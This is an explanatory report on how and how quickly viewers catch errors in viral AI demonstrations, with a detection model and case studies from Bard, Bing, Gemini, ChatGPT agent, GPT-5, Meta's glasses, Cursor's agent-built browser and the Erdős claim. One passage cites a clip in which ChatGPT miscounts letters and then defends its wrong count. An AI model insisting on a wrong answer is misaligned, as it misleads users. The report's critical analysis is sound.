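# Why Audiences Miss AI Errors in Viral Demonstrations, and What Their Silence Proves

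## How does an audience catch an error?

A *viral demonstration* shows a very large audience what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. It may come from the company that built the system, a researcher or an ordinary user, and it may be a launch event, advertisement, video or post. Viewers find some of the errors in these demonstrations, occasionally within minutes, even though nobody appoints them to look. How often they can be expected to do so depends on the kind of error and on what has to happen before one viewer's doubt becomes a correction that other people see.

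An advertisement from November 2025 is a useful example because it contained several errors and different people found them. On 12 November, the Windows account on X, which had about 8.5 million followers according to the technology news site The Stack, posted a 42-second video promoting Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. In the video, a YouTuber asks Copilot how to make the text on a Windows screen bigger. Copilot highlights the display settings, then the Scale option. When the YouTuber asks for a percentage, Copilot recommends 150%, which is already the current setting. The YouTuber ignores the recommendation and picks 200%.

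Windows Latest's *Microsoft's Copilot ad deleted after realizing Copilot made mistakes in the demo* (2025) reports that people replying to the post pointed out that the YouTuber had to choose the right size without Copilot's help. X users later added a correction about a different problem through Community Notes, saying that Windows has a separate text-size setting under Accessibility and that Copilot had gone to the wrong menu. X shows a correction like this under a post only if users who usually disagree rate it helpful. Windows Latest also tried the product and found that saying "Hey Copilot", as the YouTuber does, does not turn on Copilot Vision, which Copilot needs to highlight anything on the screen. Microsoft deleted the post about a week after publishing it.

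### Three kinds of error

What separates these problems is how much a viewer needs beyond the video itself.

A *surface error* is one that a viewer can see from the demonstration alone. The useless 150% recommendation is one example. Another is a chart from OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, in which the bar for 52.8% was taller than the bar for 69.1% (FlowingData, 2025).

A *lookup error* can be caught only by comparing the output with a source or with expert knowledge. The wrong Windows menu is one example. Another is a figure in an advertisement for Google's Gemini, whose text said that Gouda accounts for 50 to 60 percent of the world's cheese consumption (Fortune, 2025). Nothing else in the ad conflicts with that number, so a viewer has to know something about cheese or look it up.

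A *hidden flaw* does not appear in the demonstration, so finding it requires running the system, inspecting its code or data, or learning how the claim came about. The Copilot Vision problem was one. In a later Copilot holiday ad, the smart-home interface on screen belonged to a fictional company that Microsoft uses in case studies, according to a summary on the news site Slashdot of tests by The Verge.

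Whether an error is a surface error or a lookup error depends on what the demonstration contains, not on what a particular viewer knows. A Windows administrator might spot the wrong menu instantly, but only by using knowledge that the video doesn't supply. A single clip can also contain more than one kind of problem, whether it shows a failure or advertises a product. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a viral video in which ChatGPT miscounts the letter e in a word and then defends the count. Anyone who can spell can check the count, but viewers may need information from outside the clip to check which of OpenAI's models produced the answer, and therefore what the clip is evidence about.

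### The steps from error to correction

An error is publicly corrected only if someone sees the item, focuses on the incorrect detail, knows enough to doubt it, checks it, speaks up, and is heard. Each step depends on the one before it. A viewer who watches the YouTuber's face instead of the menu won't doubt the 150%, however much they know about Windows.

Social psychologists have long used a similar sequence to explain why witnesses to an emergency do or don't help. *Mobilizing the bystanders* applies it to people reporting harmful posts and lists five steps: noticing the incident, interpreting it as one that calls for help, taking personal responsibility, deciding how to help, and acting. Failure at any step prevents the witness from helping, according to *Factors associated with bystander intervention in cyberbullying*, a review of that literature.

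Many people can drop out between encountering a problem and responding to it. *How Are Bystanders Involved in Cyberbullying?* cites research in which 68% of people noticed cyberbullying when it occurred and 10% directly intervened. If both figures describe the same people, about one in seven of those who noticed intervened. That rate should not be applied to AI demonstrations, which are a different field. The drop-off is probably larger for errors that viewers have to look up, since a witness can recognise bullying without consulting a source.

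The evidence on the speaking step is closer to the subject. In *Social Correction on Social Media*, Vithanage, Ransom and colleagues (2025) showed 150 Australian undergraduates twenty claims formatted as posts on X, half of them true and half false, and compared the students' judgements of each claim with the comments they would give. The students leaned towards thinking posts false, yet they disputed posts less readily than they endorsed them. This fits the researchers' prediction that people see disputing as riskier to their reputation. The students' disputes were also more reliable than their endorsements. A spoken objection is therefore some evidence of an error, but the number of objections probably understates the number of doubts. The experiment may well overstate how much people comment in general, because the researchers chose the claims that a group of eight other students had been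 most inclined to comment on.

Even when a viewer posts a correction, few people may see it. The Copilot ad drew what Windows Latest calls the usual hate comments, and specific corrections had to compete with them for attention. Windows Central's *Baffling Microsoft ad shows Copilot AI incorrectly identifying Windows 11 setting* mentions one quoted reply, with more than 100,000 views, which noted that the YouTuber had chosen a different option from Copilot's. The same reply would have been just as correct with a dozen views, but almost nobody would have seen it. Corrections also compete with *false alarms*, which are objections to things that were in fact right.

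### The many-eyes argument

People might still expect an audience to catch an error, despite all these places to fail, because the audience is enormous and only one person needs to catch it.

The best-known version of this idea comes from software. Eric Raymond, a programmer who wrote about how volunteers built the Linux operating system, wrote in *Release Early, Release Often* that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He meant that with enough testers and co-developers, almost every problem will be identified quickly and somebody will find the fix obvious. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, objected to an earlier wording, saying that the person who finds a problem is usually not the person who understands it, and that finding it is harder.

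The argument has a simple mathematical form. Let *n* be the number of viewers, and suppose each one independently objects with probability *r*. A given viewer stays silent with probability 1 − *r*. If the viewers really are independent, the chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one objection is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

If *r* is fixed above zero, the probability of at least one objection approaches 1 as *n* grows. A large enough crowd will therefore almost certainly produce an objection, even if individual viewers are inattentive, ignorant and shy.

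For example, suppose a million people watch a demonstration that contains a lookup error. The percentages below are invented but not outlandish, and each applies to the people who got through the previous step.

| Step | Share who pass | Expected number left |
|---|---|---|
| See the item | – | 1,000,000 |
| Attend to the detail | 10% | 100,000 |
| Know enough to doubt it | 1% | 1,000 |
| Check | 2% | 20 |
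| Speak | 10% | 2 |
| Are heard | 10% | 0.2 |

Multiplying the four shares from attending to speaking gives *r* = 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.000002, or two in a million. In an audience of a million, the expected number of objectors is therefore two, and the formula gives an 86% chance of at least one. If each objection then has a 10% chance of being heard, the probability per viewer drops to 0.0000002 and the chance of an audible correction drops to 18%.

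The result is very sensitive to the guesses. If any one of the shares is ten times too high, the chance of an objection falls from 86% to 18% before the question of being heard even comes up. If one of the smaller shares is ten times too low, an objection is all but certain. Nobody has good measurements of all these shares for a real viral demonstration, so a person who appeals to the size of the audience is mostly appealing to an unstated guess about *r*. (Studies that plant known errors and count how many people find can do better, and the report comes to those later.)

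The formula also gives very different results for the three kinds of error. Catching a surface error takes no special knowledge and no separate check, so those two steps drop out. If 10% of viewers pay attention and 10% of those speak up, *r* is 1 in 100, and a million viewers yield ten thousand expected objectors. People who only watch cannot catch a hidden flaw, so their *r* is zero, and the chance that any of them objects, 1 − (1 − 0)^*n*, is zero for an audience of any size. Only people who run the system or learn how the demonstration came about can catch it, and there may be very few of them even if millions saw the video.

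### Why independence fails

The formula multiplies the viewers' chances of silence together, which is valid only if each viewer's silence is independent of the others'. That assumption fails for a real audience in at least three ways.

Viewers share blind spots, which lowers the chance that anyone objects to an error. Suppose that for half of all lookup errors, nobody in the audience knows enough to doubt them, and that for the other half, 2% of attentive viewers do. The average is still 1%, as in the table, but the chance of an objection is zero for the first half and 98% for the second, which makes 49% overall, down from 86%. Going from one million viewers to ten million raises this to 50%, and a larger audience can't raise it further because nobody knows enough to doubt the other half of the errors.

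Viewers also share a feed. They often see other people's comments alongside a post, and Vithanage and colleagues cite a body of research in which social media users rely on such comments to judge whether a post is credible. Early praise can therefore make everyone less inclined to doubt, and an early correction can show the error to thousands of people who would never have spotted it. As a result, objections cluster. This can help the public once the first correction is visible, as the reply with 100,000 views suggests, but it doesn't make that first correction more likely.

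Viewers may also assume that someone else has already checked. The cyberbullying review describes an experiment in which people's intention to intervene declined as the audience they imagined grew. If something similar holds for errors, *r* shrinks as *n* rises. For example, if doubling the audience halved each viewer's chance of objecting, the expected number of objectors would stay at two, whether a million people watched or a hundred million. It isn't clear how strong the effect is in practice. The setting matters too, since *Mobilizing the bystanders* also cites studies in which visible moderators and norms in favour of reporting made people more willing to flag posts.

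Raymond's explanation of why many eyes find software bugs depends on conditions that a video audience mostly lacks. His contributors are self-selected people who care enough to use the program, learn how it works and attempt a fix. They also differ in their tools and ways of looking, and *Release Early, Release Often* attributes the method's success to this variation. Raymond (2002), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, adds that users who don't know the source code tend to report only surface symptoms and leave out the background a developer would need. He pictures each tester as sampling a partly random set of the program's possible states, so that a crowd of testers covers many of them. Viewers of an advertisement all see the same 42 seconds, so a million viewings show no more of the system than one does.

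### "Somebody noticed" and "the audience noticed"

The many-eyes argument, even where it holds, is about whether *somebody* objects. People easily confuse this with the much stronger claim that the audience noticed. In the worked example, twenty viewers in a million confirm the error and two say so. A crowd can have a high *detection rate* (the share of existing errors that a person or group finds) while the rate for each member is close to zero.

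The Gouda figure seems to have come to light this way, since Fortune credits the travel blogger Nate Hake with noting it first. One viewer's chance of objecting can also be far above the average *r*. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president, Kevin Weil, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős. Fortune (2025) reported that Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that catalogues these problems, replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". Once Bloom had seen the post, his chance of objecting must have been close to one. For an error like that, a larger audience matters mainly because it is more likely to include the one person who will recognize the error and object.

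Which of the two claims matters depends on the goal. One blogger who notices an error is enough to get a company to change an advertisement, but the rest of the million viewers will learn the right figure for Gouda only if the blogger's correction reaches them.

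## Who noticed the errors visible in AI launch demonstrations?

In five launches between February 2023 and August 2025, the error was on the screen, where viewers could have caught it by looking closely or by checking a source. (The next section covers demonstrations whose flaw was off screen.) For each launch, it is useful to know who objected first and how long that took. The *detection lag* is the time between an error's publication and its first public correction. If the many-eyes formula is a fair guide, surface errors should have shorter lags than lookup errors, because more viewers can object to them.

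### Bard and Bing, February 2023

The first two cases are useful to compare because two rivals showed similar products to much the same public one day apart. Companies have since replaced both systems many times, so the errors are weak evidence of what current models get wrong.

*An important next step on our AI journey* (Pichai, 2023) announced Google's chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. The same day, Google posted a short animation on Twitter (now X) in which someone asks Bard which James Webb Space Telescope discoveries they could tell their nine-year-old about. In the last of its three answers, Bard credits the telescope with "the very first pictures" of any planet outside the solar system, but the Very Large Telescope in Chile took the first such picture in 2004, seventeen years before the Webb telescope launched.

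Neowin's *Google's Bard chatbot AI gets its facts wrong* (2023) reproduces a correction that the astrophysicist Grant Tremblay posted on 7 February, about one day after the demonstration. The correction names the lead author of the 2004 discovery and the instrument on the telescope. PetaPixel's *Google’s Bard AI Chatbot Shares False Photo ‘Fact’ in its Debut* (2023) quotes another correction, from an astronomer who had taken an image of a planet outside the solar system.

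Most people heard about the error from the news agency Reuters, whose reporter Coulter wrote about it on 8 February, a few hours before a Google event in Paris. By then the ad had more than 880,000 views. Fortune (2023) credits Reuters with reporting the mistake first. Reuters was the first news outlet to report it, but Tremblay had posted about it a day earlier. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by as much as 9% that day, and the company lost about $100 billion in market value. Google responded that the error showed the importance of a rigorous testing process.

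This case supports the many-eyes argument, because fewer than a million views were enough to reach at least two specialists who knew the answer and were willing to post it.

The error also seemed easy to check, but a hasty search might have misled viewers. *Google’s AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad* (Olson, 2023) reports that social media users told Google it could have caught the mistake by Googling it. In September 2022, however, NASA (2022) had announced that "for the first time" astronomers had used the Webb telescope to take a direct image of a planet outside the solar system. This was a first for that telescope, but a viewer could easily have taken it for a first in astronomy and concluded that Bard was right.

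Vice's *Bing's ChatGPT-Powered Search Has a Misinformation Problem* (2023) called Bard's answer "technically correct" because Webb did take the first image of one particular planet. That is a generous reading of "the very first pictures". Other coverage got the correction wrong. Gordon (2023), in *Google wasn’t the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo*, wrote that the Very Large Telescope discovered the first planet outside the solar system in 2004. Astronomers had been discovering such planets since the 1990s, and the telescope took the first picture of one in 2004.

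Microsoft presented its AI-powered Bing search engine to reporters on 7 February. Yusuf Mehdi, the executive who gave the demonstration, told the audience the searches were real but Microsoft had recorded them the day before, according to OnMSFT's *Bing Chat demo was filled with mistakes of its own, says report* (2023). So Microsoft had about a day to check the answers.

In one part, Mehdi opened the investor site of the clothing company Gap and asked Bing for the key points of its latest quarterly results. "Very cool. A massive time savings," he said of the summary. He then had Bing compare Gap with Lululemon, another clothing company, in a table. Much of what Bing produced was wrong, as a comparison with the two companies' reports shows. ("Adjusted" figures leave out certain one-off gains and costs.)

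| Figure | Bing's answer | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, operating margin | 5.9% | 4.6% (3.9% adjusted) |
| Gap, earnings per share | $0.42 | $0.77 ($0.71 adjusted) |
| Gap, cash | $1.4 billion | $679 million |
| Gap, inventory | $1.9 billion | $3.04 billion |
| Lululemon, gross margin | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| Lululemon, operating margin | 20.7% | 19% |
| Lululemon, earnings per share | $1.65 | $2.00 |

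Bing also misstated Gap's sales forecast as growth "in the low double digits". Gap Inc. (2022) had warned that sales could fall by a mid-single-digit percentage in the next quarter.

Dmitri Brereton, an independent researcher who studies search engines, published these errors on Monday 13 February, six days after the event. His post, dkb.blog's *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023), begins with the claim that Bing got answers completely wrong "but no one noticed". South Western Times' *Microsoft’s Bing AI made several factual errors in last week’s launch demo*, a reprint of an article by the broadcaster CNBC, reports that Brereton told CNBC he found the errors only when he looked more closely to write a comparison of the two companies' launches.

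"No one noticed" is probably too strong. OnMSFT added a note that other researchers had also found errors in the demonstration. One of them accused Brereton of plagiarism, which he denied, saying it was more reasonable to assume they had all had the same idea. The lag between the demonstration and the first published report of its errors was therefore at most six days, and shorter if one of the others published before Brereton.

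Microsoft said it had analyzed the findings and expected the system to make mistakes during the preview period. Kelly notes in *Microsoft’s Bing AI demo called out for several errors* that the company's shares were essentially flat the day after Brereton's post.

Both companies' errors were lookup errors, so the kind of error can't explain why Bard's went unnoticed for about a day and Bing's apparently for several. Nor can a lack of public interest in Bing, since more than a million people signed up to try the new version within 48 hours. If anything, Bing's errors took less expertise to check, because the correct figures for Gap were in a public press release on a site Mehdi had just opened.

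Viewers may have missed Bing's error because they had no reason to doubt the figures. An astronomer who photographs distant planets knows roughly when people started doing so, and Bard's sentence would look wrong at a glance. Hardly anyone knows Gap's operating margin by heart, and 5.9% looks as reasonable as 4.6%, so a viewer could catch Bing's error only by deciding to check a number that seemed fine. Bard's answer was also a single sentence in a short loop that people could rewatch, while Bing's figures appeared midway through a long presentation.

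### A cheese statistic and a stadium in the sea

The error Nate Hake caught in Google's early 2025 Gemini advertisement was another lookup error. The advertisement put Gouda's share of world cheese consumption at 50 to 60 percent. The correct number is hard to establish, but it isn't needed to judge the claim. Gouda's share must be below half if even one other cheese is more popular, and cheddar and mozzarella probably both are.

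Jerry Dischler, a Google executive, replied to Hake that the figure was not a hallucination (something a language model makes up), because several websites gave it. Google then removed the figure from the ad. Dischler's defence suggests a second way that checking can fail. NASA's announcement about the Webb telescope was accurate, but a searcher could misread it. With the Gouda figure, some of the websites a searcher would find were wrong, so a viewer who looked it up might have concluded that it was correct.

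The error in OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT agent in July 2025 should have been much easier to catch. ChatGPT agent carries out tasks on a virtual computer, and in the launch video OpenAI's staff asked it to plan a trip to every Major League Baseball stadium. It produced a map with one stop in the Gulf of Mexico. Yash Kumar, the product lead, said, "Cool looking map, I guess," according to Landymore's *OpenAI’s New AI Agent Takes One Hour to Order Food*.

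This is a surface error, since the map itself shows the stop in open water. Landymore illustrates it with a screenshot from Reddit, so at least one viewer had noticed it, but doesn't name that person or say when the post appeared, so the lag is uncertain. Landymore also reports no comment from OpenAI on the map. The article adds that the game times in the plan "appear to be wrong," which would be a lookup error in the same clip, though Landymore is less sure of this than of the error in the stadium's location.

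A presenter is the first member of a demonstration's audience. Kumar's "I guess" may have been a sign of doubt or just a way of talking, but he moved on. Landymore says that the presenters generally didn't comment on mistakes like these and seemed reluctant to double-check the AI's work. Two years earlier, Mehdi had praised Bing's table, saying "Look how amazing this is". Both men had a product to launch and a presentation to get through, which are poor conditions for checking anything, so a presenter's approval on stage is very weak evidence that an output is correct.

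### The GPT-5 launch: two errors, one audience

Launches are hard to compare because they differ in so many ways. OpenAI's GPT-5 launch livestream on 7 August 2025 avoids part of this problem because it contained both a surface error and a lookup error, so the company, day and initial audience were the same for both.

The surface error was in the charts. About five minutes in, a bar chart compared GPT-5 with older models on a coding test. In *GPT-5 Launch Demo Plagued With Catastrophically Dumb Errors*, Landymore (2025) describes GPT-5's bar for 52.8% as nearly twice as tall as the 69.1% bar for o3, an older OpenAI model. The 69.1% bar was exactly as tall as the one for 30.8%. FlowingData pointed out that a chart about deception, shown about half an hour in, had a bar for 50.0 that was shorter than the bar for 47.4.

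Viewers spotted the problem almost at once. Ege Erdil posted a screenshot on X on the day of the launch and nominated it as one of the worst "chart crimes" of the century. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly admitted the error, calling it a "mega chart screwup", and the company's official account apologized for an "unintentional chart crime". OpenAI corrected the charts in its blog post, but the originals are still in the recording.

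Many people assumed that GPT-5 had made the charts. Altman instead blamed human error by OpenAI's staff, saying that people "were working late and were very tired." Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* says that an AI company would hardly want to admit that its new model was responsible, and that for now the public has to take Altman's word for it. If Altman is right, viewers correctly found an error but were wrong about what it showed, because the charts would be evidence about OpenAI's preparation for the event and not about what GPT-5 can do.

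Altman explained that one slide had accurate numbers but wrong bars, while another had wrong numbers. The second slide was probably the deception chart, which gave GPT-5 a score of 50.0 and o3 a score of 47.4, even though OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes GPT-5 as less deceptive than o3 "across the board". Viewers could see that the chart's bars and labels disagreed, but anyone who sensibly trusted the printed numbers would have been misled. Viewers may therefore need outside information to correct even a surface error they can notice unaided.

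The lookup error was in an explanation of how wings produce lift. To show off GPT-5's knowledge, the presenters had it explain the Bernoulli effect, the principle that links a fluid's speed to its pressure. GPT-5's explanation went roughly as follows:

1. The top of a wing is curved, so the air going over it has farther to travel than the air going underneath.
2. It has to cover that distance in the same amount of time, so it moves faster.
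3. Faster air means lower pressure above the wing, and the difference in pressure pushes the wing up.

The second step is wrong. Nothing requires the two streams of air to reach the back of the wing together, and in experiments the air on top arrives first. A flat plate also produces lift when it is tilted into the wind, although its top and bottom are equally long. A better explanation is that the wing bends the flow of air around it, which goes along with lower pressure above the wing and higher pressure below.

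The people who objected were mainly technical readers discussing the launch online, one of whom mentioned having a PhD in aircraft design. Some called the explanation of lift completely wrong and linked to university and NASA pages debunking it. Others thought it was correct but simplified, since air does move faster over the top of a wing and the pressure there is lower. One reader pointed out that school textbooks give the same explanation. Several offered alternatives, which other readers then criticized.

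Strictly speaking, it was an error. The conclusion is true, but the step meant to explain it is false. That might be acceptable from a schoolteacher, but Altman had promised viewers "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything", and by that standard the objection was fair.

Few people outside technical circles seem to have noticed the error. Keegan (2025), in *GPT-5*, criticized the launch the next day, listing the model's failures at spelling and geography and calling the charts an "embarrassing screwup". Yet the article includes the Bernoulli demonstration among the things GPT-5 did "effortlessly". Keegan is only one journalist, but even this critical viewer reported the surface error in the charts while presenting the demonstration that contained the lookup error as a success.

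### When the objection is wrong

False alarms also harm the public, because they can discredit a sound output and make people less willing to listen to the next objection. In the Bing case, at least one false alarm spread widely and another apparently didn't.

The most famous example comes from another part of the demonstration, where Bing listed the drawbacks of the Bissell Pet Hair Eraser Handheld Vacuum, including a "short cord length of 16 feet". Brereton objected that this vacuum has no cord and that Bing had invented the drawback. News outlets liked the example because it made the machine look stupid. Vice and PC Perspective's *AI Bing Goes Bong, Gets The Answers Wrong* (2023) repeated the claim as fact, and the Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily based a headline on it, *Are the Downsides of Cordless Vacuum Cleaners 'Short Cord Length?'*

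But there is a corded vacuum with the same name, and its cord is 16 feet long. The programmer Willison (2023), who had repeated Brereton's claim in *Bing*, added an update that said "My apologies to Bing". Brereton added a note to his own post, pointing out that the product Bing cited as its source was the cordless version, so Bing had apparently attached one product's drawbacks to another. That complaint may well be right, but it is much less damning than the original accusation that Bing had made the cord up.

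The second false alarm concerned the decline in Gap's merchandise margin, which is roughly what the company earns on goods before rent and similar costs. Bing's answer gave the decline as 370 basis points (3.7 percentage points). Brereton replied that it was 480 basis points after adjusting for a one-off charge. Gap Inc. had reported a decline of 480 basis points before the adjustment and 370 after it, so Bing was right on this point and Brereton had swapped the two figures.

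Brereton's record is nonetheless very good. He disputed ten financial claims in Bing's answers, and the companies' reports and CNBC's check support him on nine. Lululemon (2022), for instance, reported the $2.00 per share that he gave. With a 10% error rate, his corrections are far more reliable than the output they correct, but they still need checking, and the outlets that repeated the vacuum story evidently hadn't checked it.

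A Meta demonstration in September 2025 drew a different kind of doubtful objection. According to Daily Dot (2025), a staff member on stage asked the AI in Meta's glasses for help with a Korean-inspired steak sauce. He interrupted the answer to ask what he should do first, and the AI went silent. When he asked again, it told him that he had already combined the base ingredients and should now grate a pear. He hadn't combined anything. He tried once more, got the same answer, and the crowd burst out laughing. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, blamed the Wi-Fi.

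The audience caught that error within seconds. Some viewers inferred that Meta had staged the demonstration, because the answer sounded like a scripted line delivered too early. Others didn't believe the Wi-Fi explanation. Jake Steinerman, a developer at Meta, gave another explanation on X. He said the demonstration had activated Meta AI for everyone in the room at once, and that the requests had overwhelmed Meta's servers.

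If Steinerman is right, the viewers who doubted the Wi-Fi were at least partly right and those who suspected staging were wrong. But overloaded servers would explain only the silence, and don't obviously explain the claim about the base ingredients. Steinerman also works for the company whose product failed. The staging theory looks wrong, but the video can't settle the matter, because everyone saw the same failure and viewers disagree about its cause.

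### Does the kind of error predict the detection lag?

The five launches only weakly support the idea that people notice surface errors sooner. The faulty GPT-5 charts went unnoticed for less than a day, as expected, but technical readers seem to have objected just as quickly to the lift explanation, which was a lookup error. Bing's errors may have gone unnoticed about five days longer than Bard's, even though both were lookup errors. How quickly people notice an error may depend more on whether it contradicts something a particular group already knows than on whether they can see it unaided.

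The kind of error seems to affect what happens after someone objects. Nobody defended the GPT-5 charts. Anyone who saw Erdil's screenshot could confirm the problem in a few seconds, and OpenAI had little choice but to apologize. To accept the objection to the lift explanation, readers had to trust one account of aerodynamics over another, so the argument continued among people who cared about it and most of the public never heard of it. Bard's error falls in between. Readers needed a source to confirm it, but the source was clear and a large news agency vouched for it. This pattern is a guess from a handful of cases and would need to be tested on a much larger set.

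Five launches are too few to prove much about whether the kind of error affects how quickly people notice it. Only one surface error, the GPT-5 charts, has a firm lag, while three lookup errors have at least an approximate one. Even if the kind of error made no difference, the charts would have a one-in-four chance of being noticed fastest of the four. They may only have tied for first.

A more serious problem is that such a list includes only errors that somebody caught. If a launch video from 2024 contains a wrong figure that nobody has checked, its detection lag is still growing, and it can't appear in any table. Lookup errors are presumably more likely than surface errors to go unnoticed. If so, the known cases make lookup errors seem easier to catch than they are, and we can't tell from those cases by how much.

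For the same reason, we can't calculate a detection rate from these launches. That would require knowing how many errors they contained in total. According to OnMSFT, Brereton had no issues with Bing's first three searches, which were about Mexican painters, Super Bowl parties and whether a love seat would fit in a Honda. Those answers may have been flawless, or they may have contained errors that Brereton had no reason to look for, having found so many elsewhere.

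| Demonstration | Error | Correct value | Kind | Who noticed | Detection lag | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard, February 2023 | Webb telescope took the first picture of a planet outside the solar system | Very Large Telescope, 2004 | Lookup | Grant Tremblay and other astronomers, then Reuters | About 1 day | Stressed the need for rigorous testing |
| Microsoft Bing, February 2023 | Gap's operating margin 5.9%, among other figures | 4.6% | Lookup | Dmitri Brereton, possibly others before him | At most 6 days | Expected mistakes during the preview |
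| Google Gemini ad, early 2025 | Gouda is 50 to 60% of world cheese consumption | Uncertain, probably far lower | Lookup | Nate Hake | Uncertain | Defended the figure, then removed it |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Baseball trip with a stop in the Gulf of Mexico | No stadium there | Surface | A Reddit user | Uncertain | None known |
| GPT-5 charts, August 2025 | Bar for 52.8 taller than bar for 69.1 | Labels right, bars wrong | Surface | Ege Erdil and many others | Less than 1 day | Apologized, blamed tired staff, corrected the blog post |
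| GPT-5 on lift, August 2025 | Air above and below a wing takes equal time | Air above arrives first | Lookup | Technical readers, who disagreed | Probably less than 1 day | None known |

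## What happens when the flaw cannot be seen in the demonstration?

The errors in the launch events were on the screen, where viewers could catch them, but some flaws don't appear there. A video of a web browser looks the same whether or not anyone else can run the code behind it, and the announcement of a mathematical proof reads the same whether the proof is new or sixty years old.

Most viewers lack the skills or access to run the program, read its code or trace where the claim came from. Even so, outsiders exposed hidden flaws in several well-publicized AI results in 2025 and early 2026, some within hours or days.

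### Did Cursor's browser work?

Cursor, a startup that makes AI coding tools, published a blog post on 14 January 2026 about getting hundreds of AI agents to work on one software project. (An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a long task step by step.) As a test, Cursor had the agents build a web browser "from scratch". They ran for nearly a week and wrote over a million lines of code, which Cursor put on the code-sharing site GitHub. Michael Truell, the company's chief executive, wrote on X that the browser "kind of works". Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, reports that Truell's post got over 6 million views.

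Two days after the blog post, the pseudonymous developer embedding-shapes (2026) published a critique, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*. The developer tried to compile the code (translate it into a program that a computer can run), but the attempt failed with 34 errors. The developer then worked back through the last 100 commits (saved versions of the code) and couldn't find one that compiled cleanly. Cursor had given no build instructions and hadn't named a version known to work, so outsiders had no obvious way to reproduce what the blog post showed.

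embedding-shapes conceded that the blog post never actually claimed the browser worked and only gave that impression. Truell's "kind of works" is a claim, though a hedged one, and on 16 January nobody could have confirmed it by downloading the latest code.

Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the project, replied on the forum Hacker News as wilsonzlin. He said his system sometimes left the code incomplete, as it had at the time of the post, and that he had now added a newer version that fixed the problem. By 19 January there were build instructions too. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, followed them and got a working browser window. Google's homepage and Willison's own blog both looked mostly right, but the homepage had badly styled buttons and a huge plus icon, and the blog repeated a closing quotation mark where it didn't belong. Willison called the results "very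 impressive".

Willison and embedding-shapes tested different versions, so Willison's result doesn't refute embedding-shapes's. But they disagree about whether the earlier code would build. In a later discussion started by the user lumpa, Willison said that the project had been able to build the whole time, and that people had seen GitHub's automatic checks failing and wrongly assumed that the code didn't compile. That can't be the full explanation, because embedding-shapes had run the compiler, not just looked at the checks, and Lin, again as wilsonzlin, acknowledged that "there were some build errors".

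But embedding-shapes also went too far in suggesting that the browser had never compiled. In the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin said he had deliberately let the agents introduce small errors, because requiring every version to compile would have held up the other agents. He said the errors usually disappeared after a few commits. With about 2,000 agents working at once, there could nearly always be an error somewhere, even if no single error lasted long. At their peak, the agents also made thousands of commits an hour, a rate at which 100 of the project's nearly 30,000 commits would take less than six minutes. So a run of 100 broken versions is roughly what Lin's method might produce, and is little evidence of whether the code compiled a day earlier. It probably did compile at some point, since Cursor had pictures of the browser's output.

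embedding-shapes also guessed that the agents had never run the compiler. When Lin showed the system to Willison on 22 January, the agents' activity log included a standard command for checking whether code compiles. That was a later run, so it doesn't prove what happened in the first one, but it makes the guess look unlikely.

Other developers claimed instead that the agents had only combined existing software. Their main evidence was the project's list of components, which included parts of Servo, an open-source browser engine, and QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript. Another forum user replied that the accusers had read the list without checking how the code used those components. According to this user, the Servo parts only did jobs such as splitting a page's HTML into pieces and matching style rules to them, and a library called Taffy handled two kinds of page layout. Lin said the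 agents were developing most of the rest themselves. The glitches in Willison's screenshots support him, because a browser that just wrapped an existing engine would have drawn Google's buttons correctly.

The critics were right that "from scratch" was an exaggeration. Lin agreed that the agents could have written some of the borrowed parts themselves, and he began removing those parts. He told Willison that he had never specified which parts the agents should write. The JavaScript engine had also started from a copy of Lin's personal parser project, and the engine was switched off when he demonstrated the browser.

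The quality of the agents' own code is a separate question. A self-described browser expert who posts as polyglotfacto agreed that the agents had done more than wire up dependencies, but called the result "a uniquely bad design" that could never support a real browser engine. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gave it 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, which puts it among the worst 5% of the systems the company sees. At that level, a change takes about four times as long as in a well-built system. The company sells the software that produced this score and didn't test how accurately the browser displays pages. Still, both assessments suggest that the code was in poor shape even after it compiled, though Cursor had presented the browser as an experiment, not a finished product.

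Even with all the code public, it remained unclear who had repaired the build. Truell had said that the agents worked for a week without human intervention, and forum users asked Lin whether an agent or a person had then fixed it. Some of them searched the project's history and found that a Cursor agent had been at least somewhat involved, but they also found commits under several user names. This doesn't settle the question, because public code is much weaker evidence of who fixed a program than of whether it compiles.

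### What "open" meant in the Erdős claim

Code would not have helped people much in finding the flaw in Kevin Weil's October 2025 claim about GPT-5 and the ten Erdős problems. The flaw was in the meaning of "open", which Thomas Bloom had defined. His website marks each problem as open or solved.

The claim started out accurate. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) traces how it grew:

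1. On 12 October, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI praised GPT-5's literature search. He wrote that it had "solved" problem 339, in quotation marks, by realizing that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier.
2. The mathematician Mark Sellke reported that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems that were "listed as open".
3. Weil changed this to "previously unsolved" and added that the problems had been open for decades.

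Unlike Bubeck's readers, who knew how GPT-5 had got its answer, Weil's readers had to guess. The Decoder points out that "found solutions" in Weil's post can mean either working out a proof or finding one in a library.

Bloom replied that a problem is "open" on his site if he personally doesn't know of a paper that solves it. GPT-5 had found such papers. Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that the original post soon disappeared and that OpenAI staff who had spread it apologized.

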